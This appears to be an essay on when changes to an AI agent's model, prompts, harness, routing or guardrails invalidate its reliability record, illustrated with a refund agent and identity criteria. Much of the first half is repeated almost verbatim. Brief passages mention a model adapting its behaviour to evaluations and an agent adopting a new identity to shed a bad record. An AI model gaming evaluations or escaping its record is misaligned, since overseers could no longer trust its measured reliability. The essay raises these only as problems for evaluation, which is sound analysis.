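# Which configuration changes invalidate an AI agent's reliability record

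## What a reliability record is and what an agent consists of

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task in several steps. The model reads a request, calls tools such as a database search or a payment service, reads the results, and continues until it has an answer. An agent's reliability record is the accumulated evidence of how often it did its tasks correctly and safely, and under what conditions. A good record gives a company reason to allow the agent more freedom.

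An agent's behavior depends on its configuration, which consists of the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), settings, prompts, tools, filters, serving software and stored memory. Several companies can change parts of it while the agent's name stays the same. After some of these changes, though not all, the reliability record no longer describes the current agent.

Suppose an agent issues refunds of up to $100 for an online shop. Over three months it handled 1,000 cases, and the staff who checked them judged 970 correct. Its success rate is 97%, and the 95% confidence interval, the range of underlying rates that fit this count reasonably well, is about 95.7% to 97.9%. The full record has four parts: the agent's configuration, the type of case (refund requests of up to $100), the result (97% judged correct), and the period (those three months). The interval accounts only for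 chance variation in which cases came in. It does not account for a new model, $500 refunds, a stricter definition of "correct", or the rush of returns after Christmas.

People often leave out the first part. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, give the example of two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. The gap is evidence about the models if both ran inside the same surrounding software. If each ran inside its own tuned agent, the scores compare two complete agents, and nobody can credit the gap to the models alone. The paper therefore asks evaluators to declare a "candidate boundary", the list of components being tested. For the refund agent, that boundary must include everything the shop relies on, including the prompt and tools. An edit to the prompt then changes the candidate, but whether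 the result still counts as the same system is a separate question.

### What a success rate leaves out

The third part of the claim, outcomes, also gives less information than it appears to. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to separate accuracy from four other properties, which it measures with twelve metrics.

Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it gets the same task again. Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the estimated success rate over repeated runs, and the agent's score is the average over tasks. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and a task that passes half the time scores 0. Suppose one refund agent fails on the same 30 of 1,000 cases every time, while another has a 3% chance of failing on any case. Both are 97% accurate, but the first scores 1.0 for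 consistency and the second about 0.88. The first is much easier to manage because the shop can find out what the 30 cases have in common and send them to a person.

Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when conditions get worse, such as when tools time out, a database returns its fields in another order, or a customer words the request differently. Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence tracks its success. Safety, in their narrow sense, combines how often the agent breaks a constraint with how bad the breach is, scored as 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. They keep safety out of the overall average because averaging would hide rare disasters. The refund agent's record is weak evidence about such disasters. Even if none of its 30 errors was a payment above the limit, zero in 1,000 cases is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%,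 or one such payment in every 330.

These properties do not always rise and fall together. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose a good deal but overall reliability only a little. Calibration and safety improved, consistency hardly did, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which is a concern for a refund agent, although the newest models committed far fewer violations overall. The evidence is narrow, covering 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline-service tasks, with one version of the surrounding software for each set. But it is enough to show that a configuration change could leave the 97% unchanged and still invalidate the record, for instance by turning small underpayments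 into double payments.

### One request, part by part

Suppose a customer writes that a $64 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The message first reaches the harness (also called a scaffold), the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and manages its context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the harness builds this input in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same pattern applies here. The harness gathers instructions, tool definitions, a description of the agent's permissions, any instructions the user has configured, and some facts about the environment, then adds the user's message at the end.

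All of that text except the request is the instruction stack. For the refund agent, it would include a system prompt with the shop's refund policy and a definition of each tool that gives its name, purpose, and arguments. But the shop may not see every word that reaches the model. In Codex, the client supplies the instructions and tool definitions, but OpenAI's server supplies the system message and sets the order of these first items.

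If the agent has persistent memory, information stored in one session and read in later ones, the harness adds the relevant entries too, such as a note that this customer reported another broken lamp in May. Zhu and colleagues point out that the harness usually determines what the agent keeps and retrieves, while the model determines how the agent uses that information.

The request now goes to the model's host, which may pass it through a filter and a router, the component that decides which model answers. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* describes both. On several Claude models, safety classifiers can decline a request. If the deployer has turned on default fallback, Anthropic's system then retries the request on another model, which Anthropic selects based on the type of refusal. Later turns of that conversation can go straight to the substitute model for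 about an hour. A request about a broken lamp is unlikely to trigger a classifier for malware or pathogens, but a shop that asks for one model by name can get an answer from another.

The chosen model's weights then run on the serving stack, which consists of the inference software, the numerical precision and the hardware. The same weights and input can produce different output under different inference software, and in a multi-step task one small difference can change every step that follows.

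The model outputs either a reply to the customer or a tool call, here an instruction to refund $64 on a certain order. Before any money moves, the call should pass through the guardrail layer. This layer consists of the filters, permission rules and approval steps that can block or alter inputs, outputs and actions. For example, a rule in ordinary code can reject any refund over $100, whatever the model produced. If the call passes, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the earlier text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a reply instead of a call. When the text grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. In Codex, part of the shorter version is encrypted, so the client cannot read all of the text the model will work from.

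Published accounts divide agents into parts differently. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and counts guardrails as part of the harness. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator IMDA, lists eight components, with controls and logging as separate items. The grouping matters little for a reliability record, as long as the list includes every part.

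### Who can change what

IMDA also lists the parties in the chain behind an agent: model developers, platform providers, tool providers, the system's builder, its deployer, and its end users. One company can hold several of these roles. The table assumes the shop built its own harness and rents a model from a hosting provider.

| Part | Who usually controls it | What the deployer can see of a change |
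|---|---|---|
| Router | Hosting provider, or the deployer if it runs its own | Often the name of the model that answered; rarely the routing rule |
| Harness | Deployer | Everything, if it built the harness; little, if it bought a finished product |
| System prompt and tool definitions | Deployer, plus text that the provider or an outside tool server adds | Its own text, but not all of the rest |
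| Tools | Deployer for internal tools, outside firms for the others | Its own changes; for outside tools, whatever the supplier discloses or the logs reveal |
| Persistent memory | Deployer sets the rules; users and the agent supply the content | The entries, if it keeps and reads them |
| Weights | Model developer | A new version name, if the provider gives one |
| Serving stack | Hosting provider | At most a signal that something changed |
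| Guardrail layer | Provider for its classifiers, deployer for its own rules | Its own rules; for the provider's, only the refusals |

The signals in the right-hand column provide limited information. In the reference for its hosted chat models, Microsoft does not guarantee that a repeated request returns the same result, and it points deployers to a "system fingerprint" in the response for monitoring changes to the backend. The shop could use the fingerprint to detect a change, but not to identify what changed or whether it matters for refunds. OpenAI marks a response when its content filter has removed something. Anthropic names the model that served each response, but does not publish its default fallback routing for each model.

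A signal is also useless to people who don't know where to look for it. When outside evaluators tested Claude Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, flagged prompts went automatically to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had graded.

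A shop that buys a finished agent sees even less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that 23 were fully closed at the product level and almost all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Its example of an agent builder for businesses is HubSpot's Breeze, where the customer fills in templates and the platform selects the model automatically. Neither the customer nor the platform fully controls the resulting agent or can see everything the other contributed. Published test results don't supply the missing information, since only four of the 30 agents had safety documentation about the agent itself rather than its underlying model.

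Changing one part of an agent can also change another. Codex ships with instructions specific to each model, so switching the model changes part of the prompt. Bolin notes that outside servers that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, can change their list of tools in the middle of a conversation. An agent's configuration may therefore differ from last week's even if its operator has edited nothing.

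### How much an unchanged agent varies

An agent's results vary from run to run even when no part of the agent changes. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) provides the best measurement of this variation. The study tested twelve setups, combining three open-weight models, two harnesses and two randomness settings. It ran each setup ten times on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs with automated tests that check whether a fix works, for a total of 60,000 single-task runs. The gap between a setup's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation across its ten runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

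Turning off the randomness by setting the temperature to 0 did not help much. The model should then always pick the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), so identical input should give identical output. But rounding errors and the way a server batches requests still affect the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. In one pair of runs, the model produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a bug, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run looked in a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the bug.

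Many individual tasks can switch between pass and fail while the total score stays steady. One of the setups solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time, so for about 37% of tasks the outcome depended on the attempt. A task whose outcome differs between two runs is a flip. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), a baseline agent ran the same 100 tasks twice at temperature 0 and scored 88, then 91. Six tasks went from pass to fail and nine from fail to pass, so there were 15 flips but a net change of only three.

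Variation between runs is easy to mistake for the effect of a change. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), on a system for diagnosing rare diseases, reports a test that removed components that run after the diagnosis and so could not affect it. The score on 624 patients still moved, and the paper concludes that differences of 1 to 2.5 points between single runs are no larger than resampling produces. Someone who did not know that the components run after the diagnosis might have attributed the difference to their removal.

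How much results vary between runs depends on the task. In *MemCode* (2026), six repeats of a test with 1,540 questions about stored conversations stayed within 0.84 points of one another. *ARIA* (2026), which studies an agent that tests car infotainment systems, reports that scenarios of one to three navigation steps came out the same in all five runs, while those of more than seven steps were less stable. This would be consistent with small differences compounding, but the comparison covered only six scenarios. Grading can also add variation. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), full repeats with GPT-5.4 had a standard deviation of 1.21 points, and regrading the same finished runs with a language model gave 0.95.

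Some differences between runs don't affect reliability. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tool-using tasks. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (a similarity of 0.87 out of 1) but varied more in the arguments they passed (0.69). When the order of tools was stable, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was not. Variation in arguments had no detectable link to success. I would not apply that last result to refunds, because one of the arguments is the amount of money.

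## What a reliability record is and what an agent consists of

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task in several steps. The model reads a request, calls tools such as a database search or a payment service, reads the results, and continues until it has an answer. An agent's reliability record is the accumulated evidence of how often it did its tasks correctly and safely, and under what conditions. A company has reason to give an agent more freedom once the agent has a good record.

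An agent's behavior depends on its model's weights (the numbers that training produced), settings, prompts, tools, filters, serving software and stored memory. Together these make up its configuration, and several companies can change parts of it while the agent's name stays the same. Some changes leave the reliability record as good as it was, but after others it no longer describes the current agent.

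Suppose an agent that issues refunds of up to $100 for an online shop handled 1,000 cases over three months, and the staff who checked them judged 970 correct. That is a success rate of 97%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 95.7% to 97.9%, which is the range of underlying rates that fit a count of 970 reasonably well. The full record is a claim that this configuration (1), on refund requests of up to $100 (2), gave the correct outcome in 97% of cases (3) over those three months (4). The interval accounts only for chance variation in which cases came in, not for a new model, $500 refunds, a stricter definition of "correct", or the rush of returns after Christmas.

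People often leave out the first part. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe two models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks. The gap is evidence about the models if both ran inside the same surrounding software. If each ran inside its own tuned agent, the gap is evidence about two complete agents and can't be credited to the models alone. The paper asks evaluators to declare a "candidate boundary", which specifies the components being tested. For the refund agent, the boundary has to include everything the shop relies on, including the prompt and tools. Editing the prompt therefore changes the candidate, but whether the result still counts as the same system is a separate question.

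### What a success rate leaves out

Outcomes, the third part of the claim, are also less informative than they seem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation and nuclear engineering to separate accuracy from four other properties, which it measures with twelve metrics.

Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when it gets the same task again. One way to score it is to estimate each task's success rate p over repeated runs, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. A task that always passes or always fails scores 1, and one that passes half the time scores 0. Suppose one refund agent fails on the same 30 of 1,000 cases every time, while another has a 3% chance of failing on any case. Both are 97% accurate, but the first scores 1.0 for consistency and the second about 0.88. The first is much easier to manage because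 the shop using it can find out what the 30 cases have in common and send them to a person.

Robustness is how much of its accuracy an agent keeps when conditions get worse, such as when tools time out, a database returns its fields in another order, or a customer words the request differently. Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence tracks its actual success. Safety, in the paper's narrow sense, combines how often the agent breaks a constraint with how severe the breach is, scored 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The paper excludes safety from its overall average because averaging would hide rare disasters. The refund agent's record is weak evidence about such disasters. Even if none of its 30 errors was a payment above the limit, zero such payments in 1,000 cases is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.3%, or one in 330.

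These properties do not always improve together. Across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, Rabanser and colleagues found that accuracy rose considerably but overall reliability rose only a little. Calibration and safety improved, consistency hardly did, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test, the most common violation across the models was wrong charges and refunds, a concern for a refund agent, although the newest models committed far fewer violations overall. The evidence is limited to 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 airline-service tasks, with each set run on one version of the surrounding software. Still, if these properties can change separately, a configuration change could invalidate the record without changing the 97%, for instance by turning small underpayments into double payments.

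### One request, part by part

Suppose a customer writes that a $64 lamp arrived broken and asks for a refund. The message first reaches the harness (sometimes called a scaffold), which is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and manages its context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, builds this input, and the same pattern applies here. The harness gathers a set of instructions, a list of tool definitions, a description of the agent's permissions, any instructions the user has configured, and some facts about the environment, then puts the user's message last.

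The instruction stack is all of that text except the request. For the refund agent, it would include a system prompt with the shop's refund policy and a definition of each tool, giving its name, what it does, and which arguments it takes. However, the shop may not see all the text that reaches the model. In Codex, for example, the client supplies the instructions and tool definitions, but OpenAI's server supplies the system message and decides the order of these first items.

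If the agent has persistent memory, which is information it stores in one session and reads in later ones, the harness also adds the relevant entries, such as a note that this customer reported another broken lamp in May. Zhu and colleagues point out that the harness usually determines what the agent keeps and retrieves, while the model determines how the agent uses it.

The request now goes to the model's host, which may pass it through a filter and a router, the component that decides which model answers. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* describes both. On several Claude models, safety classifiers can decline a request. If the deployer has turned on default fallback, Anthropic's system then retries the request on another model, chosen by Anthropic based on the type of refusal. Later turns of that conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an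 hour. A shop that asks for one model by name can therefore get an answer from another, although a request about a broken lamp is unlikely to trigger a classifier for malware or pathogens.

The chosen model's weights run on a serving stack, which consists of the inference software, the numerical precision and the hardware. Zhu and colleagues note that the same weights and input can yield different output under different inference software, and that in a multi-step task one small difference can change everything that follows.

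The model outputs either a reply to the customer or a tool call, here an instruction to refund $64 on a certain order. Before any money moves, the call should pass through the guardrail layer, which consists of the filters, permission rules and approval steps that can block or alter inputs, outputs and actions. For example, a rule in ordinary code can reject any refund over $100, whatever the model produced. If the call passes, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the earlier text and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a reply instead of a call. When the text grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. In Codex, the shorter version includes encrypted content, so the client cannot read everything the model will work from.

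Published frameworks group these parts differently. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and counts guardrails as part of the harness. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's regulator IMDA, lists eight components, with controls and logging as separate items. The choice of grouping matters little for a reliability record, as long as no part is left out.

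### Who can change what

IMDA also lists the parties involved in an agent: model developers, platform providers, tool providers, the firm that builds the system, the deployer, and the end users. One company can hold several of these roles. The table assumes the shop built its own harness and rents a model from a hosting provider.

| Part | Who usually controls it | What the deployer can see of a change |
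|---|---|---|
| Router | Hosting provider, or the deployer if it runs its own | Often the name of the model that answered; rarely the routing rule |
| Harness | Deployer | Everything, if it built the harness; little, if it bought a finished product |
| System prompt and tool definitions | Deployer, plus text that the provider or an outside tool server adds | Its own text, but not all of the rest |
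| Tools | Deployer for internal tools, outside firms for the others | Its own changes; for outside tools, whatever the supplier discloses or the logs reveal |
| Persistent memory | Deployer sets the rules; users and the agent supply the content | The entries, if it keeps and reads them |
| Weights | Model developer | A new version name, if the provider gives one |
| Serving stack | Hosting provider | At most a signal that something changed |
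| Guardrail layer | Provider for its classifiers, deployer for its own rules | Its own rules; for the provider's, only the refusals |

The signals in the right-hand column provide limited information. In the reference for its hosted chat models, Microsoft does not guarantee that a repeated request returns the same result, and it points deployers to a "system fingerprint" in the response for monitoring backend changes. The shop could use the fingerprint to detect a change, but not to identify what changed or whether it matters for refunds. OpenAI marks a response when its content filter has removed something. Anthropic names the model that served each response, but does not publish its default fallback routing for each model.

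A signal also doesn't help people who don't know where to look for it. When outside evaluators tested Claude Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, flagged prompts went automatically to the older Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event rather than in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to learn which model they had graded.

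A shop that buys a finished agent sees even less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that 23 were fully closed at the product level and almost all relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. In HubSpot's Breeze, its example of an agent builder for businesses, the customer fills in templates and the platform selects the model automatically. Neither the customer nor the platform fully controls the resulting agent or sees everything the other contributed. Published test results do not supply the missing information, since only four of the 30 agents came with a safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than its underlying model.

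The parts of an agent can also depend on each other. Codex ships with instructions specific to each model, so switching the model also changes part of the prompt. Bolin notes that outside servers that supply tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents, can change their list of tools during a conversation. An agent's configuration may therefore differ from last week's even if the operator has edited nothing.

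### How much an unchanged agent varies

An agent's results vary from run to run even when no part of it changes. The best measurement of this variation comes from Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues with automated tests to check each fix. They combined three open-weight models, two harnesses and two randomness settings into twelve setups and ran each setup ten times, for a total of 60,000 task attempts. The gap between a setup's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation across its ten full runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points.

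Turning off random sampling by setting the temperature to 0 did not help much. At that setting the model is meant to always pick the likeliest next token (a word or piece of a word), but rounding errors and the way a server batches requests still affect which token it picks when the choice is close, so identical input can give different output. In one pair of runs, the model produced the same 93 tokens of reasoning about a coding task, then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The first run looked in a single file, put its patch in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole directory and succeeded.

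An agent's total score can stay steady while the outcomes of many individual tasks change. One of the setups solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% of tasks at least once but only 15.5% every time, so the outcome varied between attempts for about 37% of tasks. A task whose outcome differs between two runs is a flip. In *REFLEX with Jev for Efficient Selective Control in LLM Agents* (2026), a baseline agent attempted the same 100 tasks twice at temperature 0 and scored 88, then 91. Six tasks went from pass to fail and nine from fail to pass, so the score changed by only three despite 15 flips.

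Random variation between runs is easy to mistake for the effect of a change. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a paper on a system for diagnosing rare diseases, tested the system without components that run after the diagnosis and so could not affect it. The score on 624 patients still changed, and the paper concluded that differences of 1 to 2.5 points between single runs are no larger than resampling produces. Someone who did not know that these components ran after the diagnosis might have attributed the difference to their removal.

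How much results vary between runs depends on the task. In *MemCode* (2026), scores from six repeats of a test with 1,540 questions about long conversations stayed within 0.84 points of one another. *ARIA* (2026), on an agent that tests car infotainment systems, reports that scenarios of one to three navigation steps came out the same in all five runs, while those of more than seven steps were less stable. Small differences that compound with each step could explain this, but the comparison covered only six scenarios. Grading can also add variation. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), full repeats with GPT-5.4 had a standard deviation of 1.21 points, and having a language model regrade the same finished runs gave a standard deviation of 0.95.

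Runs can differ in ways that don't affect reliability. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) ran six models ten times on each of 19 tool-using tasks. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order (a similarity of 0.87 out of 1) but varied more in the arguments they passed (0.69). When the order of tools was stable, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% when it was not. Variation in arguments had no detectable link to success. The last result may well not apply to refunds, where one of the arguments is the amount of money.

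The shop can measure its own agent's variation by rerunning the same 1,000 cases against a dummy payment service, with every part unchanged. The SWE-bench figures do not apply here, because a score near 100% has less room to vary. If each case independently had a 3% chance of failing, the standard deviation between reruns would be about 0.54 points, and two reruns would usually score within 1.5 points of each other. If the same 30 cases failed every time, the score would not change. A configuration change matters to the record only if the shop can distinguish its effect from this variation. A drop from 97% to 96% on those cases after a prompt change could easily be chance, but a drop to 93% almost certainly is not.

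## When two agent versions count as the same system

Suppose the shop rewrites one paragraph of the refund policy in its agent's system prompt and changes nothing else. Whether the 970 correct decisions still count for the edited agent depends on what makes two versions the same system. Under component identity, two agents are the same if their parts are the same, so the shop now has a new agent with no record. Under behavioral equivalence, two agents are the same if they behave alike, within a stated tolerance, on the tasks that matter. The shop does not yet know whether the two versions meet this second criterion, because nobody has tested the edited one.

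### Same parts

Philosophers have argued since antiquity about whether an object remains the same after its parts are replaced, usually through the Ship of Theseus. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, *Material Constitution*, the ship's keepers replaced its worn parts one by one until none of the originals remained, and philosophers in Athens debated whether it was still the same ship. Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder in *The Ship of Theseus*, a passage from a 1655 book, by imagining that a man had kept the old planks and reassembled them in the same order. There would then be two ships, one with the original's continuous history and the other with its material.

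The strictest form of component identity is mereological essentialism, which holds that a thing has all its parts necessarily. *Mereological Essentialism* sets out the philosopher Roderick Chisholm's version, which says that if y is a part of x, then x could not exist without y. Chisholm took this to imply that anything that is ever a part of x remains a part of it for as long as x exists. On this view, editing an agent's prompt produces a different agent, just as replacing a ship's plank produces a different ship.

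Treating every changed version as a new system would make reliability records nearly useless. The refund agent needed three months to handle 1,000 cases. If some part changed every week, each version would handle only about 77. If 75 of those were correct, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 91% to 99%. Even if the agent made no payments above the limit, the shop could not rule out such payments occurring in one case in 26. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Ferrario, 2025) calls the doctrine "too strict to be useful", since only things that never change could persist.

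Treating any change as creating a new system also erases bad records. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an ancient comic scene in which a debtor argues that his matter has changed since he borrowed the money, so he is not the man who owes it. The creditor hits him, then uses the same argument to deny responsibility for the blow. An operator could likewise try to disown a run of double refunds by changing a comma in the agent's prompt. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) presents an economic model in which an agent can take a new identity after misconduct, which resets its reputation score and the depth of its track record, so it loses any good history along with the bad.

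Milder versions of component identity work as a default. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) proposes a trust layer for networks of agents. When a provider changes the backend behind an agent's listing, earlier evidence expires and the agent has to pass validation again. *The Moving Target* (2026), an audit of trust scores for open-source chat models, supports a similar but narrower rule that nobody should assume a score carries over to later generations of a release line without measuring again. Such rules are easy to apply because they require only a version number. But if they covered every part of an agent, correcting a typo would require the same retesting as replacing the model.

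Matching parts also don't guarantee matching reliability, because people's lists of parts are usually incomplete. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compared three open-weight models at several hosting providers with local copies and found significant deviations under the same model name. Incomplete lists matter more than an unchanged agent's run-to-run variation, which does not damage a record by itself because a record describes a rate. The world around an agent can change too. In one of Ferrario's examples, two systems do the same job, and the accuracy of one starts to fall although nothing else about it is different. The same could happen to the refund agent if customers found a new way to trick it.

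### Same behavior

Ferrario has the most developed version of behavioral equivalence for AI systems. It builds on Carrara and Vermaas's theory of artifacts, in which an airplane and a rocket are not the same artifact, even though both fly, because they work on different principles. Most AI systems have no standard design to compare, so Ferrario compares their trustworthiness instead.

In this theory, a system's function is what it produces and from what, such as a credit score from financial data. Its trustworthiness profile is the list of commitments it has to keep, such as accuracy above 90% or a false positive rate of at most 7.5% across demographic groups. Its trustworthiness level, written τ(t), is a number for how well it keeps those commitments at time t. Regardless of its components, a system at time t₁ is the same system at t₂ if and only if it has the same function, the same profile,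 and τ(t₁) = τ(t₂). The same test applies to two systems at one moment.

In a toy example, accuracy is the only commitment. The level is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if it is from 70% up to but not including 90%, and 0 if it is lower. The refund agent, at 97%, has level 1. If the prompt edit cut its accuracy to 91%, the level would still be 1 and the agent would count as the same system, although its mistakes would have tripled from 30 to 90 per 1,000 cases. A further drop to 89.9% would make it a different system. Whether two versions count as the same therefore depends mostly on the thresholds, which Ferrario leaves to the people who build and use the system. A shop that cares about the difference between 97% and 91% needs narrower bands.

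Ferrario then imagines two machines that start work in a warehouse on the same day. Both sort parcels onto tracks, but they run different deep-learning models. They have the same function and commitments. As long as their levels are equal, they are identical as sorting robots, even if their accuracy or safety differs. The managers find this hard to accept because the machines cost different amounts to design and maintain.

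Cost is a poor reason to doubt that two machines are equally reliable. One better reason is that a single overall level can hide a trade of safety for accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their average for a similar reason. The warehouse could avoid this problem by requiring equal levels on each commitment separately. But it cannot know that the levels are equal until it has measured both machines, so the criterion does not justify applying one machine's record to another that nobody has tested.

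Changing the standard a system must meet can also make it a different system. In another of Ferrario's cases, a company takes its general-knowledge assistant into a second country with stricter laws. Engineers fine-tune the model, add content moderation and write a new "user safety" commitment. The chief executive calls the result just another version, while the engineers insist that there are now two systems. The engineers are right under the criterion, since the profiles differ. The refund agent would also become a different system if the shop redefined "correct" to require a polite explanation, even if every part stayed the same, because the old 97% was measured under the earlier definition.

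The hardest case for the theory is a fitness app. A bug worsens its workout suggestions for some users, which lowers its trustworthiness. Engineers replace the model, keep the commitments, and run a few tests that show trustworthiness back at its original level. The marketing team wants to sell the app as a new product at a higher price, and Ferrario finds this justified because the old system "did not persist". But by the formula, which compares levels at two times, it is the same system, since the level before the bug equals the level after the overhaul. Ferrario counts it as a new system by also requiring a continuous path between the two times, and likens the app to a watch that someone takes apart and puts back together, which on this account is a new watch made of old parts.

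For reliability records, comparing the starting and final configurations makes more sense. If the shop installs a bad prompt on Monday and restores the old one on Tuesday, the restored agent is the configuration that produced the 97%, so discarding that evidence would be a waste. Monday's mistakes are still evidence of how well the shop tests its changes. In the app's case, the "few tests" are weak evidence that the new model is equivalent to one with months of good service.

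### Small losses that add up

Ferrario requires levels to be equal, not just "close enough", because sameness should be transitive. If A is the same as B, and B is the same as C, then A should be the same as C. Ferrario warns in the appendix that a rule based on the distance between levels can easily violate this.

Suppose the shop accepts any update that loses no more than 2 percentage points, and five updates in a row lose exactly 2.

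| Version | Success rate | Loss from previous version | Loss from original | Level in the toy example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97% | – | – | 1 |
| Update 1 | 95% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Update 2 | 93% | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Update 3 | 91% | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Update 4 | 89% | 2 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Update 5 | 87% | 2 | 10 | 0.5 |

Each update passes when the shop compares it with the previous version, but after the last update the agent gets 130 cases in 1,000 wrong, up from 30. Under Ferrario's toy levels, update 4 would fail because it drops accuracy below 90%.

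In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) define an agent's identity as the set of attributes that stay within a tolerance ε between every pair of times in some period. Checking every pair catches gradual drift, because the first and last versions are one of the pairs. But they also assume that being within ε is an equivalence relation, which requires it to be transitive, and it usually isn't for an ordinary distance.

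US medical device regulation has long allowed such chains. A company can get a device cleared through the 510(k) process by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, its predicate, which may itself have been cleared this way. *Left to Their Own Devices* traces one chain back from a 2008 test that identifies where a tumor began. Its predicate was 2005 software that helps diagnose autoimmune disorders, whose own predicate was a 1995 kit that tests for illicit drugs. All three use a computer program to compare samples with a database. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that the AI devices cleared through 510(k) in 2024 relied on 141 different primary predicates, 137 of which had themselves come through 510(k). The process leaves room for devices to drift from their earliest predicates, though this does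 not show that any of these devices is worse than those before it.

Drug trials are a closer parallel to the refund agent because they measure the loss as a number. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is at most negligibly worse than the standard one. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment can become the comparison for the next generation of trials, so that effectiveness declines over time. *A victim of its own progress*, which discusses migraine prevention drugs, recommends basing the permitted loss at least partly on the comparison drug's original trials against placebo.

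The equivalent for an agent is to compare each version with the one that earned the record. Under that rule, the shop accepts update 1 and rejects update 2, which is 4 points below the original. Two accepted versions can differ by as much as 4 points, if one is 2 above the original and the other 2 below, but no accepted version can be more than 2 points worse than the agent the shop decided to trust. The drawback is that the shop has to keep the original's test cases and results, and the provider may have retired the original model by the time a later version is tested. A later version can become the reference point once it has handled enough cases to have its own record.

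### Inputs nobody tested

The main objection to behavioral equivalence is that agreement on tested inputs is weak evidence of agreement on untested ones. Suppose one version of the refund agent takes the price from the order database and another takes it from the customer's message. On 1,000 requests that state the correct price, both refund the same amounts. But if a customer claims that a $64 lamp cost $95, the first version refunds $64 and the second refunds $95.

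Researchers documented this problem in machine learning well before current agents existed. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found that one training process can yield many models that score equally well on held-out data but can behave very differently in deployment. Its examples ranged from medical imaging to language processing. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a parallel with black-box software testing, where passing results apply only to the execution paths the tests exercised. If a model adapts its behavior to the evaluation, even exhaustive testing of one kind may not be enough.

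Knowing how two versions are built can help predict where their behavior will differ. *Position* (Cherep, Singh and Maes, 2026) cites an experiment on two kinds of robot movement controller: a learned policy that reads the robot's sensors, and a simple oscillator that produces a fixed rhythm and ignores the sensors. The oscillator was competitive on the usual benchmarks, but when the sensors became noisy, the learned policy got much worse and the oscillator kept working. Anyone who knew how the two were built could have predicted this without running the test. Similarly, reading the refund agent's prompt and tool definitions would show where each version gets its price, which would suggest testing them with a dishonest customer.

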